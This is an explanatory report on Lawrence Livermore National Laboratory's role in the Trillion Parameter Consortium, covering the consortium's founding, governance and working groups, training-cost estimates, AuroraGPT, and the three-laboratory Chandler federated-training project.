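# Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the Trillion Parameter Consortium

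## What the Trillion Parameter Consortium is and how Livermore joined it

The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) is a voluntary international network of national laboratories, universities, supercomputing centres and companies that work on very large artificial intelligence (AI) models for science. Its founders announced it in November 2023 with 59 partner organisations, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL, or Livermore) in California.

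The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy (DOE), oversees Livermore and the other weapons laboratories. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes its core task as designing nuclear warheads and keeping the US stockpile safe, secure and effective, and says that more than 5,000 of its staff contribute to that work. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so its weapon designers rely on laboratory experiments and on simulation, which requires some of the world's largest computers. Livermore also does open research in fields such as fusion, drug design and earthquake modelling. Its largest computer, El Capitan, is primarily for stockpile work, and it has a companion system, Tuolumne, for open science.

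The consortium's name refers to the size of a model. A language model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function, and its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, a computer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A foundation model is trained this way on broad data, and users can then adapt it to many tasks. An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 (a billion billion) calculations a second.

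The founders wanted a foundation model for science. Charlie Catlett, the consortium's executive director, told BigDATAwire that they shared the goal of models able to act as "a scientific assistant", and that reaching it meant measuring and improving how well models reason about science (*The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower*, 2025).

### From exploratory talks to the announcement

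Martin (2024), in *ALCF Resources and Argonne Initiatives in AI for Science*, dates the consortium's start to 2023, when organisations in Europe, Japan and the United States began to explore whether they could build such models together. Argonne National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory near Chicago, was central to these talks. Quigley (2023), in *NOV 10*, recalls that Ian Foster of Argonne visited Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO, that year to discuss the consortium. Foster and Quigley later appeared on the founding list as their institutions' contacts.

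The first workshop took place at Argonne in August 2023. The consortium's planning slides, *Generative AI for Science*, probably come from that meeting. They are undated, but they mention Llama 2 and Claude 2, which were released in July 2023, and show that the founders still needed volunteers, a website and an executive committee. The founders wrote that they had been studying the feasibility of trillion-parameter models for science since 2020, which fits Martin's later date if the first three years were mostly technical work and the search for partners came afterwards. They wanted to build the most powerful foundation models for science in the world, and acknowledged that the most capable models of the day, such as GPT-4 and Claude, were all privately owned.

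Argonne announced the consortium on Friday 10 November 2023, in a release that partners republished, among them Brookhaven National Laboratory, as *New International Consortium Formed to Create Trustworthy and Reliable Generative AI Models* (2023). The release set out three aims:

- to build an open community of researchers who share methods, tools and workflows for large models in science and engineering;
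- to start and coordinate projects, on a voluntary basis, so that groups do not duplicate one another's work;
- to create a global network of resources and expertise.

In the planning slides, the founders had described the second aim more bluntly, as coordinating "loosely (voluntarily)" specific models at specific sites and deciding case by case what everyone could do together and what smaller groups should do on their own.

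The work fell into three areas. One was training data, with teams organised by scientific field. Much scientific knowledge is recorded in sequences, tables and measurements, but a language model learns from running text. For genomics, the founders suggested combining an organism's name, a gene's name, a plain description of what the gene does and the DNA sequence in a single record. A scientist's question would then share words with the description, and the model could learn to connect those words to the sequence. The founders noted that this idea was untested.

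Another area covered the models' architecture, training, speed on particular machines and later uses. The founders planned a series of models with 7 billion, 70 billion, 200 billion and finally 1 trillion parameters, with the smaller ones as pilots. The remaining area covered crosscutting questions, above all how to evaluate a model for bias, trustworthiness and "goal alignment", meaning whether it works toward what its users intend.

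According to a covering note reproduced in the SCI Institute's *TPC Announced with Founding Partners*, the consortium was still developing its governance and membership process when it was announced. It had over 500 participants from nearly 70 organisations in its Slack workspace.

### Livermore on the founding list

The published list gives 59 organisations, each with a named contact. Thirteen are DOE laboratories, including all three NNSA weapons laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia). Ten are companies, mostly chip and computer makers such as NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Cerebras. The list omits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had built the leading private models, but includes Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer.

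Livermore's contact was Brian Van Essen, a computer scientist who joined the laboratory in 2010. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Brian Christopher Van Essen profile*, he led the Informatics Group in its Center for Applied Scientific Computing from 2015 to 2023 and built LBANN, an open-source toolkit for training neural networks on supercomputers. He is now a senior principal computer scientist in Livermore Computing, the division that runs the machines, and leads its work on AI and deep learning. (The profile has "superintelligence" where a reader would expect "artificial intelligence", presumably because of a September 2026 executive order that, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, told federal agencies to swap the terms.)

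He was an obvious person to name. His publications from 2017 include one on software for cancer research with Rick Stevens of Argonne, who became the consortium's leading spokesman, and Prasanna Balaprakash, later the contact for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He wrote another, on operating systems for exascale machines, with Pete Beckman, later Northwestern University's contact. These ties came from DOE programmes that began years before the consortium. The profile does not mention the consortium.

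There is no public account of how Livermore joined, who approached the laboratory, who there agreed, or what it committed to do. The planning slides list Argonne, Oak Ridge, Brookhaven, Berkeley and Pacific Northwest as laboratory participants, but the list ends with an ellipsis, so Livermore may already have been in the plan or may have joined during the autumn.

One slide, a diagram of the whole scheme, does show a place for a weapons laboratory. In it, "DOE and NNSA Exascale Systems" train two families of models, one for open science and one for national security. The November announcement covers only science, and the version of the diagram that Martin presented in October 2024 shows only the open-science family. Neither document explains whether the founders dropped the national security models or moved them out of an open consortium. Livermore was still on the list in the Trillion Parameter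 Consortium's *Accelerating AI for Science and Engineering At Scale* (2026), by which time the network had 2,000 participants from more than 100 organisations.

### Why the founders thought no single laboratory could do it

Part of the founders' case was the cost of training, which a short calculation can estimate. For every token it reads, the computer performs about 6 operations per parameter: roughly 2 to run the token through the model and 4 to work out how each parameter should change. The planning slides use the same figure. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore about

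6 × N × D operations.

A common rule of thumb sets D at 20 tokens per parameter. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, trace it to work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. A model of 10^12 parameters would then need 2 × 10^13 tokens, and the bill comes to

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

A computer that sustained 10^18 operations a second would need 1.2 × 10^8 seconds, or about 3.8 years, to finish the job. At five times that rate, it would need about 280 days.

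The founders' own estimate was lower, at one to three months on an exascale system. They assumed that Aurora, Argonne's exascale machine, would run at 2 × 10^19 operations a second. That is far above the exascale threshold, but training can use shorter, less precise numbers than physical simulation can, and the same chips process them much faster. The one-month case also assumed only about 6 trillion tokens, or about 6 per parameter. With the full 20 per parameter, Aurora would need about 70 days at that speed, still within their range. The estimate depends almost entirely on the speed the machine can sustain.

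It also leaves out interruptions. The founders estimated that one month of computing would take three or four months of real time, and three months would take about nine. Large training runs at the time had crashed 10 to 30 times, so somebody would have to watch the machine day and night and restart the run from a saved copy. Evaluation and later improvement might add another 30 per cent to the computing.

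Few public laboratories can give a machine to one project for that long. Argonne's computing centre awards most of its time through yearly peer-reviewed calls, and at Livermore, stockpile work has priority on the largest system. According to the announcement, such training is "intractable on all but the largest systems" and would require large teams from many institutions.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the computing alone. By the founders' own figures, one laboratory with one exascale machine could train the model in a few months, and companies were already working near that scale alone. The founders also did not plan to join their computers into a single machine, since each model was to have its own site. Sharing saves more work on the data, because several groups can reuse a cleaned data set or a good test of chemical reasoning, while a month of computing time on Aurora can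 be used only once. The founders wanted about 30 trillion tokens to start with, covering general text, code, genomics, materials, particle physics and climate. A large laboratory such as Livermore works in most of these fields, but if every group prepared the whole collection itself, each would repeat much of the others' work. *Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Accelerating AI for Science* (2024), which describes a workshop in Hamburg, lists both burdens, computing on an unprecedented scale and the "inherently multidisciplinary task" of preparing the data.

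Training can also now require less computation than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a small part of the network, so only the active parameters count in the formula of 6 operations per parameter per token. The founders had left open which kind to build. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) describes an openly developed model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, and 18 trillion tokens of training data. By the same formula, training it takes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. A dense model of equal size would need about 23 times as many on the same data.

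The 20-token ratio also applies only to a particular problem, which is how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data. For cases where the data run out before the computing does, Vegesna and colleagues propose training much larger models repeatedly on the same text.

The consortium is named for a model size that only the largest commercial systems were approaching in November 2023. By October 2026, anyone could download Kimi K3, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, which *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) uses as a worked example.

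### A network without a model of its own

In slides, Martin describes the consortium as "an informal, virtual consortium". It owns no supercomputer. BigDATAwire credited it with the computing capability to create its own foundation models because its members ran nine of the ten fastest systems in the world. Those systems belong to the members, and each member decides what runs on its own, so Livermore's membership does not entitle the consortium to use El Capitan.

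The consortium is also not a funder. Its aims concern sharing and coordination, with no mention of grants, and the recorded funding for participation comes from outside the consortium. For example, the European Union funds EuroTPC, a project led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center that sets up a European office for the consortium, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

There is no single TPC model. CORDIS describes the goal as openly available language models that rival the largest private ones, and the founders always expected separate efforts with separate owners. They listed two in their slides, AuroraGPT and GPT Fugaku, each named after the supercomputer meant to train it. Martin describes AuroraGPT as "Argonne-led with external collaborators". Such projects can use the consortium's data work and tests, but no member has to join them, and a member's own AI research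 does not become consortium work just because the member belongs to the TPC.

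## How the consortium is run and what its working groups do

Since the consortium owns no supercomputer and pays for no research, its leaders have little to decide beyond membership, working groups and events. Most of them come from Argonne, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in Spain and RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute. These three are the founding organisations, and each has a seat on the executive committee. The 59 founding partners are the organisations on the list of November 2023, which includes Livermore and the three founding organisations.

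### Three governing bodies

BigDATAwire described the consortium's structure in March 2025. An executive committee sets broad policy and oversees membership. Its members are Rick Stevens for Argonne, Mateo Valero for Barcelona and Satoshi Matsuoka for RIKEN. (BigDATAwire calls them the directors of the three organisations, but Stevens is one of Argonne's associate laboratory directors and Matsuoka heads RIKEN's computing centre.) A planning and strategy team keeps the calendar, suggests new working groups and helps to organise events. A technical steering group sets goals for the working groups, reviews their progress and looks for duplicated effort. The first leaders were to serve for about 12 to 18 months. BigDATAwire did not name the members of the planning team or the steering group.

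On the day that article appeared, BigDATAwire's publisher, Tabor Communications (2025), announced a partnership with the consortium to produce and promote its 2025 conference. The article probably describes how the consortium's leaders meant it to work, and there is no independent account of how it works in practice.

A partner such as Livermore has no seat on the executive committee, and no published rule gives it a vote. It can offer people for the other two bodies, lead a working group, and propose conference sessions or send staff to them. Its influence therefore depends mostly on how much work its staff volunteer to do. It keeps full control of its own people, data and machines.

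European members have begun to organise their influence on the consortium through the EU-funded EuroTPC project. It started on 1 May 2026 and will run for three years with about €1.5 million, according to EuroHPC JU's *New EuroHPC Project to Strengthen Europe’s Role in AI for Science* (2026). Barcelona and its partners in Finland, Italy, France and Germany intend to make sure that European views count in the consortium's strategic decisions. They will also set up advisory boards of experts from European computing centres, according to CORDIS. The DOE laboratories have no documented equivalent. Argonne has a seat on the executive committee, but nothing indicates that it represents the other laboratories there.

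### How many members

Published membership counts differ. BigDATAwire reported growth from 150 to over 1,400 participants in the first 18 months, but gave 1,200 elsewhere in the same article. In 2026 the consortium reported 2,000, while Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Trillion Parameter Consortium 2026* (2026) gives just over 800 "active participants". The consortium may be counting everyone who ever joined the Slack workspace, and Argonne only those who still take part, but neither organisation published a definition.

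The number of organisations is also uncertain. It rose from 59 at the announcement to 82 in March 2025 and "over 100" by May 2026, although the list the consortium published with the last figure has 89 entries. The Trillion Parameter Consortium's (2026) conference home page still gave 82, in the previous year's wording, so perhaps nobody had updated it.

The consortium's European kick-off in Barcelona in June 2024 drew over 180 people from 17 countries. AIwire counted over 130 people on the first day of TPC25, the consortium's first large conference, and the organisers expected 500 at TPC26 a year later.

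### The eight groups in Barcelona

The founders divided the work into data, models and crosscutting questions, and the first Slack channels followed that division. Eight working groups met in Barcelona. Martin lists problem statements and leaders for six of them.

| Working group | Problem it took on | Leaders' institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture and performance | Which model design and training software suit a trillion-parameter model on exascale machines | Oak Ridge, Tokyo Institute of Technology, Université de Montréal/Mila |
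| Data and training workflows | How to select and prepare large scientific data sets, and how to use specialist knowledge in doing so | Pacific Northwest, Argonne |
| Skills, safety and trust evaluation | Few tests of language models concern science | Argonne, University of Chicago, Barcelona |
| Biology, cancer and drugs | How to build shared data and tests for biological models and account for bias and safety | Argonne, RIKEN, Barcelona |
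| Scientific software | Why models write poor scientific code, and how to make it reliable | Argonne (two leaders), Northwestern University |
| Training the community | Too few scientists with AI skills, and too little diversity among them | Argonne, Barcelona, CINECA (Italy) |
| AI hardware | No published statement | Not published |
| Healthcare | No published statement | Not published |

The six groups had 17 leadership positions. People from the three founding organisations held ten of them, including six held by people from Argonne across five of the groups. Nobody from the three weapons laboratories led a group.

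The architecture group had a difficult choice of training software. New model designs were appearing almost weekly, and each of the main packages for training on many processors supported only some of them. A laboratory that picked a package early might be unable to train the design it later wanted. The software group's main obstacles were that models had been trained on little scientific code and that programmers did not yet know how to phrase their requests.

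Groups do most of their work at meetings. According to BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Preview* (2025), a typical session lasts 90 minutes and opens with four to six short talks, followed by discussion. The talks mostly report work that the speakers' institutions had already started. Hackathons give members more time to build something together. Argonne hosted the first in October 2024, and members planned another for Helsinki in May 2025. Martin wrote that the aim after Barcelona was to find concrete projects that could not succeed without several groups.

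### What had changed by San Jose

TPC25 took place in San Jose, California, from 28 to 31 July 2025. ACCESS (2025) announced 15 working groups for the meeting, nearly twice as many as in Barcelona. That count probably includes some that did not yet exist, since the programme mixed established groups with prospective ones and informal meetings that the organisers hoped would become groups.

Six of the Barcelona groups have clear successors in the Trillion Parameter Consortium's *Sessions*, and Argonne staff helped lead all six. The data group became "Data Workflows, Agents, and Reasoning Frameworks" (DWARF). An agent here is a language model connected to tools. The model chooses an action (such as running a simulation), other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Even in DWARF's session on scientific data, five of the nine talks had agents or agentic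 AI in their titles.

In 2024 the software group's leaders said it was well known that generative AI wrote poor scientific code. A year later they described its performance as strong and turned to agents that plan, write and check programs. The architecture group, which originally focused on training, added inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. The evaluation group had four sessions, more than any other group.

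Healthcare no longer had its own group, but the biology track covered cancer and population health and may have absorbed the subject. There was also no group called AI hardware, although separate sessions covered energy use and running models as a service at computing centres.

Newer sessions covered materials science, fusion, the Earth system and the electricity grid. Another covered federated training, in which several sites train one model by exchanging weights while each keeps its own data. Livermore led none of the sessions. Three scientists from Los Alamos led one on trustworthiness in scientific machine learning, so staff at a weapons laboratory could take a visible part if they wished.

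### AuroraGPT and the missing trillion

AuroraGPT has the strongest claim to being the consortium's own model, but Argonne pays for it. It was one of the two model projects in the founders' plans, and its leaders include Stevens; Charlie Catlett, the consortium's executive director; and Ian Foster and Franck Cappello of Argonne, who led the consortium's data and evaluation groups. Thakur (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, describes it as an internal project funded from Argonne's Laboratory Directed Research and Development fund, which a DOE laboratory can spend on research of its own choosing.

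Martin gave the project's goal in October 2024 as one trillion parameters. The model that Argonne can be shown to have trained has 7 billion. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* calls it AuroraGPT-7B-2T, after its 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. The team started from the design of Meta's Llama 3 and changed the sizes of the inner layers to suit Aurora's chips. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the training took about

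6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

A dense trillion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need about 1,400 times as many. Thakur planned to move up from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion and beyond, but there is no public record of a finished AuroraGPT model with 70 billion or more.

A laboratory can still use a small model to answer some of the project's questions, such as whether scientific papers and data improve a model otherwise trained on web text. The team also tried the founders' idea of turning database records into text. When they put each record into a fixed template, the text was so repetitive that a model would tend to memorise it. They had more success asking a language model to describe each record, with instructions to use every field and stay close to the facts.

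Other laboratories could reuse some of the tools. One estimates how hard a PDF will be to read and chooses a method that uses less or more computing power accordingly. Another removes near-duplicates from collections of hundreds of millions of documents.

By September 2025 Argonne was running four versions of AuroraGPT and about 25 other models on its inference service, which was then open only to Argonne staff and users of its computing centre. Argonne opened the service to researchers across the United States in May 2026 and still offered AuroraGPT on it, according to TechIntelPro's *Argonne Launches AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026). A scientist who needed the most capable model would have had little reason to choose AuroraGPT, because the service had also offered a version of Llama with 405 billion parameters since at least autumn 2025. The AuroraGPT project remains active,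 and Argonne National Laboratory's *Publications* page for its team lists papers from 2026.

Larger models have run on Aurora. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes work that Intel did separately from AuroraGPT. Intel is a member of the consortium and made Aurora's processors. The team's largest model has 220 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for each token. When the team increased the number of processor units from 384 to 12,288, just under a tenth of the machine, each unit still did about 90 per cent as much useful work as before. This is good evidence that Aurora can handle training at this scale. The team did not finish training the model, stopping at 100 billion tokens because it only wanted to show that the method scaled. It trained its 7-billion-parameter model on 40 times as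 much text.

In September 2025, the consortium's leaders were still discussing a joint model. The Trillion Parameter Consortium's *TPC Breakout Descriptions* (2025) lists six "potential TPC-wide initiatives", including an "Open Frontier Model" that would use computers and data at many member institutions. This was more ambitious than the founders' original plan, in which each model had its own site. Another proposal was a larger AI system for science that would start with the best closed commercial models and add the open one later. The leaders hoped to advance these ideas at quarterly hackathons starting in January 2026. Nothing public shows that training of the joint model has begun, and the consortium has not produced a trillion-parameter model.

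### From model size to agents

TPC26 took place in Baltimore from 31 May to 3 June 2026, with about 40 breakout sessions planned. Foster's talk was titled "Scaling from Parameters to Processes: Why Agents Matter for Trillion-Parameter AI", and other sessions covered self-driving laboratories, research teams of people and agents, and the safety of agentic systems. Argonne National Laboratory's session list shows that the groups on data, evaluation and model architecture continued.

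Stevens had given a reason for this turn at TPC25, by analogy with Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of partial speed-ups in computing. If AI makes a share *p* of a research project *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that reading, simulation and analysis take half of a project's time, and laboratory work takes the other half. If AI makes the first half 100 times faster, the whole project still goes only about twice as fast. A better model raises *s*, which soon stops helping. Agents that also schedule experiments and operate instruments could raise *p*.

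Another, more practical reason was that by 2026 members could download open-weight models far larger than any they had trained themselves, so they could start connecting such models to simulations and instruments at once. The consortium was still interested in model size, and later in June 2026 it held a workshop at ISC (2026), a supercomputing conference, on how to run trillion-parameter training reliably on existing machines.

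### The Genesis Mission

Dario Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, was scheduled to open TPC26 with a talk on the Genesis Mission, the department's national programme of AI for science. Stevens was scheduled to speak on how AI agents could contribute to it. The programme's goals are similar to the consortium's, but it has far more money. One of its aims is to build a national AI platform for research. More than a dozen federal agencies now take part.

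DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to bring companies into the programme. In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion to it in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. DOE had separately offered $293 million for research teams and required the larger teams to include an industry partner.

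The TPC and the Genesis consortium are separate bodies, and no published agreement connects them. Nvidia and AMD also belong to the TPC. Google Cloud had joined the TPC by May 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which are contributing to the Genesis consortium, were not on the TPC's list that month.

For a DOE laboratory, Genesis is now a more likely source of money and computing for a large AI project than the TPC. The TPC still offers regular contact with groups in Europe and Asia, which Genesis, as a programme to strengthen American science, has less reason to provide. European funders also have regional aims. EuroHPC JU, for example, expects EuroTPC to strengthen Europe's "digital autonomy and competitiveness". At TPC26, Stevens was to moderate a panel of officials from DOE, the US National Science Foundation and RIKEN on how such national and regional programmes could work together.

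## What Livermore has contributed

There is clear evidence that Livermore belongs to the consortium and does a good deal of work on large AI models, but very little evidence connects that work to the consortium. No public record shows a working group, conference talk or model that Livermore staff produced through the consortium, although some of the consortium's work is not public.

### Membership

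Livermore appears on the Trillion Parameter Consortium's founding list of November 2023, the June 2024 list in Martin's slides, and the list the consortium published in May 2026. These lists show that the laboratory joined and stayed, but they don't describe what members do. The 2026 list gives the world ranking of each member supercomputer in the top ten, and Livermore is the only member with two, El Capitan and Tuolumne.

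### Work through the consortium

Livermore leads none of the working groups or sessions with published leaders, and the available copy of the Trillion Parameter Consortium's TPC25 programme lists no Livermore speaker. That copy is hosted outside the consortium's website and may differ from the final version. It does list staff from the other two weapons laboratories. Los Alamos led a session, and a Sandia researcher was due to speak on the errors that text-recognition software makes with scientific documents.

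None of the five keynote speakers that the Trillion Parameter Consortium named for TPC26 was from Livermore, and the laboratory was not among the four institutional sponsors (Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and RIKEN). Livermore staff may have taken part in some of the more than 150 short talks and informal meetings that the organisers also planned.

There is no known announcement from Livermore about its staff's role in the consortium, though other DOE laboratories have published such announcements. Brookhaven National Laboratory's version of the founding release added that its researcher Shantenu Jha would co-lead a working group. In December 2023, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Joining Forces for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) named Neeraj Kumar, a chief data scientist, as the leader of the laboratory's part. Kumar later co-led the data group with Ian Foster. Argonne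 National Laboratory's *Argonne at TPC26* (2026) publicised Argonne staff's help in planning the 2026 conference.

A commitment might also appear in NNSA's plans for the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, which pays for the weapons laboratories' simulation codes and largest computers. The *ASC FY24 Implementation Plan* (Hoang, Neely and colleagues, 2023) is unlikely to settle the matter, because it dates from August 2023, three months before the consortium's announcement. The next year's plan, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (2024), has a chapter on AI projects at all three laboratories, which does not mention the consortium.

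None of this proves that Livermore was inactive. Programmes name speakers but not everyone who attends, and Martin's slides mention "many private channels used by specific project teams" in the consortium's Slack workspace. A Livermore engineer could have spent two years giving advice on training software in those channels without any public record of it.

### El Capitan and Tuolumne

El Capitan was the second-fastest supercomputer in the world in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It reached 1.809 × 10^18 operations a second on a standard test that involves solving a very large system of linear equations. LineShine, a new machine in Shenzhen, China, took first place with 2.198 × 10^18. Tuolumne, El Capitan's companion system for open science, was 12th on an earlier list, according to IT Brief UK.

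Few consortium members could ever run a job on El Capitan. The 2025 plan was to move the machine to a classified network for stockpile work at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, which would divide up its time every six months. Tuolumne would suit joint work better, but no consortium project is known to have used it.

### Training software, proteins and design agents

Brian Van Essen, Livermore's contact on the founding list, has worked on large-scale training for more than a decade. He and his colleagues published LBANN, their training toolkit, in 2015. When many processors train one model together, each works on different examples, and they must constantly exchange the parameter changes they calculate. These exchanges can take longer than the calculations. A 2016 paper he co-wrote dealt with quantization, which means sending the changes as shorter, less precise numbers.

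His recent work uses AI for chemistry and biology. His staff page, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Brian Christopher Van Essen*, describes two projects:

- FLASK, which he led, developed AI agents for molecular discovery. Livermore paid for it from its Laboratory Directed Research and Development fund, the same kind of internal money that Argonne used for AuroraGPT.
- ElMerFold, which predicts protein structures, was the first complete AI workflow on El Capitan. It was a finalist for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, an award for achievements in supercomputing.

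The page gives no speed or accuracy figures for either project, so the prize committee's choice is the only outside judgement of them on the page. It also lists Van Essen as Livermore's contact for the infrastructure part of the Genesis Mission.

The 2025 plan is more specific about AI in Livermore's simulations. A neural network called Hermit replaces slow atomic-physics calculations inside Hydra, a code the laboratory uses for fusion. Hermit is reliable only for conditions like those in its training data, so the workflow can retrain it when a simulation moves outside those conditions. Livermore staff also fine-tuned openly available language models on the source code and manuals for the laboratory's software.

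In *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable*, Westlund (2026) told an external review that by April 2026 the computing division was running open-weight models on its own machines, with search tools and connections that let a model use the centre's services. Livermore would have had something to contribute to two TPC25 sessions on running models as a service, which had speakers from centres in Texas, Pittsburgh, Finland and Taiwan, among others.

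### Chandler, a model from three weapons laboratories

Livermore's clearest collaboration on a language model is Chandler, a prototype it developed with Los Alamos and Sandia in 2025. Sandia led the project, and NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme funded it. Chandler is named after a city in Arizona that the team treats as a symbolic midpoint between the laboratories, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*.

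Each laboratory has documents that commercial models were not trained on and that it cannot easily give to the others. Retrieval, the usual way to connect a model to private documents, finds relevant passages and adds them to the user's question. This does not help a Livermore scientist if the passage is in a Los Alamos archive that Livermore cannot search. With federated training, the laboratories can train a shared model on all three collections without moving the documents.

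One round works like this:

1. A central server sends every laboratory the same starting weights.
2. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents, using its own computer.
3. Each sends its changed weights back to the server, but none of its documents.
4. The server averages the three sets of weights and sends out the result, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

In the standard method, called federated averaging, a site with more data counts for more. If the three sites have n₁, n₂ and n₃ training tokens, n is the total, and training leaves them with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the new shared weights are

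w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + (n₃/n) × w₃.

Suppose the sites have 100 million, 300 million and 600 million tokens, so that their shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. One parameter starts at 0.50 everywhere. After local training it is 0.44 at the smallest site, 0.58 at the middle one and 0.52 at the largest. The server computes

0.1 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.53

and does the same for every other parameter. A plain average would give about 0.51, because the smallest site would pull as hard as the largest. The choice matters for Chandler because the laboratories' own collections are of unequal size. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, names federated averaging as the method for the larger models but does not give the shares.

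The result differs slightly from training on all the data in one place. Between exchanges, each copy drifts towards its own site's data, and an average of three specialised models can be worse than one model trained on all the data mixed together. More frequent exchanges reduce the drift but require sending the whole model between sites more often.

### How the laboratories built it

The team continued training Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and later added a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Each laboratory trained its copy with Torchtitan, an open-source package from Meta, while Nvidia's open-source NVFlare managed the training rounds and moved the weights.

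Torchtitan mattered because Livermore's El Capitan has AMD processors, while the Los Alamos and Sandia systems in the original design have Nvidia ones. Researchers from Sandia and Livermore showed that the package runs well on both, including on El Capitan. This is the most specific technical contribution by Livermore staff that Sandia Lab News reports.

In one test with the 70-billion-parameter model, each AMD processor handled about 638 tokens a second and each Nvidia processor about 391. The two runs divided the model among processors differently, so the gap may not be due to the chips alone, and the AMD runs often timed out. At 6 operations per parameter per token, each AMD processor therefore performed about 2.7 × 10^14 operations a second. If that speed held at a much larger scale, 10,000 such processors would need about 17 months for the trillion-parameter training run the consortium's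 founders had in mind.

The team tested the method on about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers posted online since January 2024. The Llama models' own data ended in December 2023, so the papers were new to them. The team split the collection into three nearly equal parts and compared a model trained on everything in one place, a model trained on Sandia's part alone, and a federated model. Carlson reported these training times in August 2026:

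| Model size | All data in one place | Sandia's part only | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion parameters | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion parameters | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished |

(The largest model took less time than the middle one because it ran on 64 processors instead of 4.)

Ideally, three sites working at once would finish in about the time one site needs for its third of the work. The federated runs took 4 hours longer than that for the smallest model and 13 hours longer for the next smallest, partly because jobs had to wait in queues on shared computers. Both runs still finished well before the single-site versions.

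The federated runs used two Sandia machines, Hops and El Dorado, and one at Livermore, RZAdams, a smaller version of El Capitan. Carlson lists no Los Alamos machine, so one of Sandia's presumably stood in for that lab's. The runs made two passes through the papers in eight rounds, so the sites exchanged weights about four times per pass.

The times do not measure the federated model's quality. The team chose public papers so that it could compare the federated model with the single-site version, but Carlson's slides include no quality scores. The test was also easy, since three similar slices of one collection should cause little drift. The laboratories' own documents differ more from one another, and Sandia's first batch came to only about 150 million tokens.

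Much of the engineering dealt with memory limits. The NVFlare software ran on login nodes, the shared computers through which users reach a supercomputer, which have little memory to spare. One copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 130 gigabytes, and whichever machine computes the average has to handle several. For the larger models, the team therefore gave up an alternative called swarm learning, in which a randomly chosen site does the averaging and every site therefore needs enough memory to do it. Changes to how NVFlare packages and streams the weights have since removed the memory bottleneck, and quantization has reduced the data that the sites must send. Reliability is still a problem because the server and all the sites must stay in constant contact, even though they are idle most of the time, and a lost connection can stop the run.

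### The agreement and the risk of memorised data

The laboratories also needed permission to exchange weights. The executives who run the computing programme at the three sites signed a memorandum of understanding that covers how each laboratory manages its data and how weights move between them. Without it, the laboratories might have had to negotiate every transfer separately.

Such an agreement matters because language models can memorise passages from their training text and repeat them when prompted, especially passages that occur many times. A laboratory that receives the shared model could then extract text it had no right to read, even though the laboratories never exchanged documents. Sandia Lab News describes preventing this as work still to be done.

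NNSA wants a model that has learned what the documents contain, and in technical work the valuable content is often a single number, such as the strength of an alloy at a given temperature. A correct answer reveals the number even if it copies no text from the documents, so filters against verbatim copying would not catch it. The laboratories may therefore also have to restrict who can question the model.

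### Why a weapons laboratory would want both

NNSA has practical reasons for federated training. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that paid for Chandler, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need to train and retrain models on classified data for years to come. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, the project aims to shorten the time it takes to modernise nuclear weapons, now more than a decade. The Trillion Parameter Consortium, which is open and has members in Asia and Europe, has no role in that classified work.

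The consortium could still help with Chandler's starting models, training software and first test data, which all came from outside the weapons laboratories and were publicly available to download. A laboratory that depends on such tools benefits from knowing the people who write them and learning early what fails at scale. These benefits are a likely motive for joining, though Livermore has not published its reasons.

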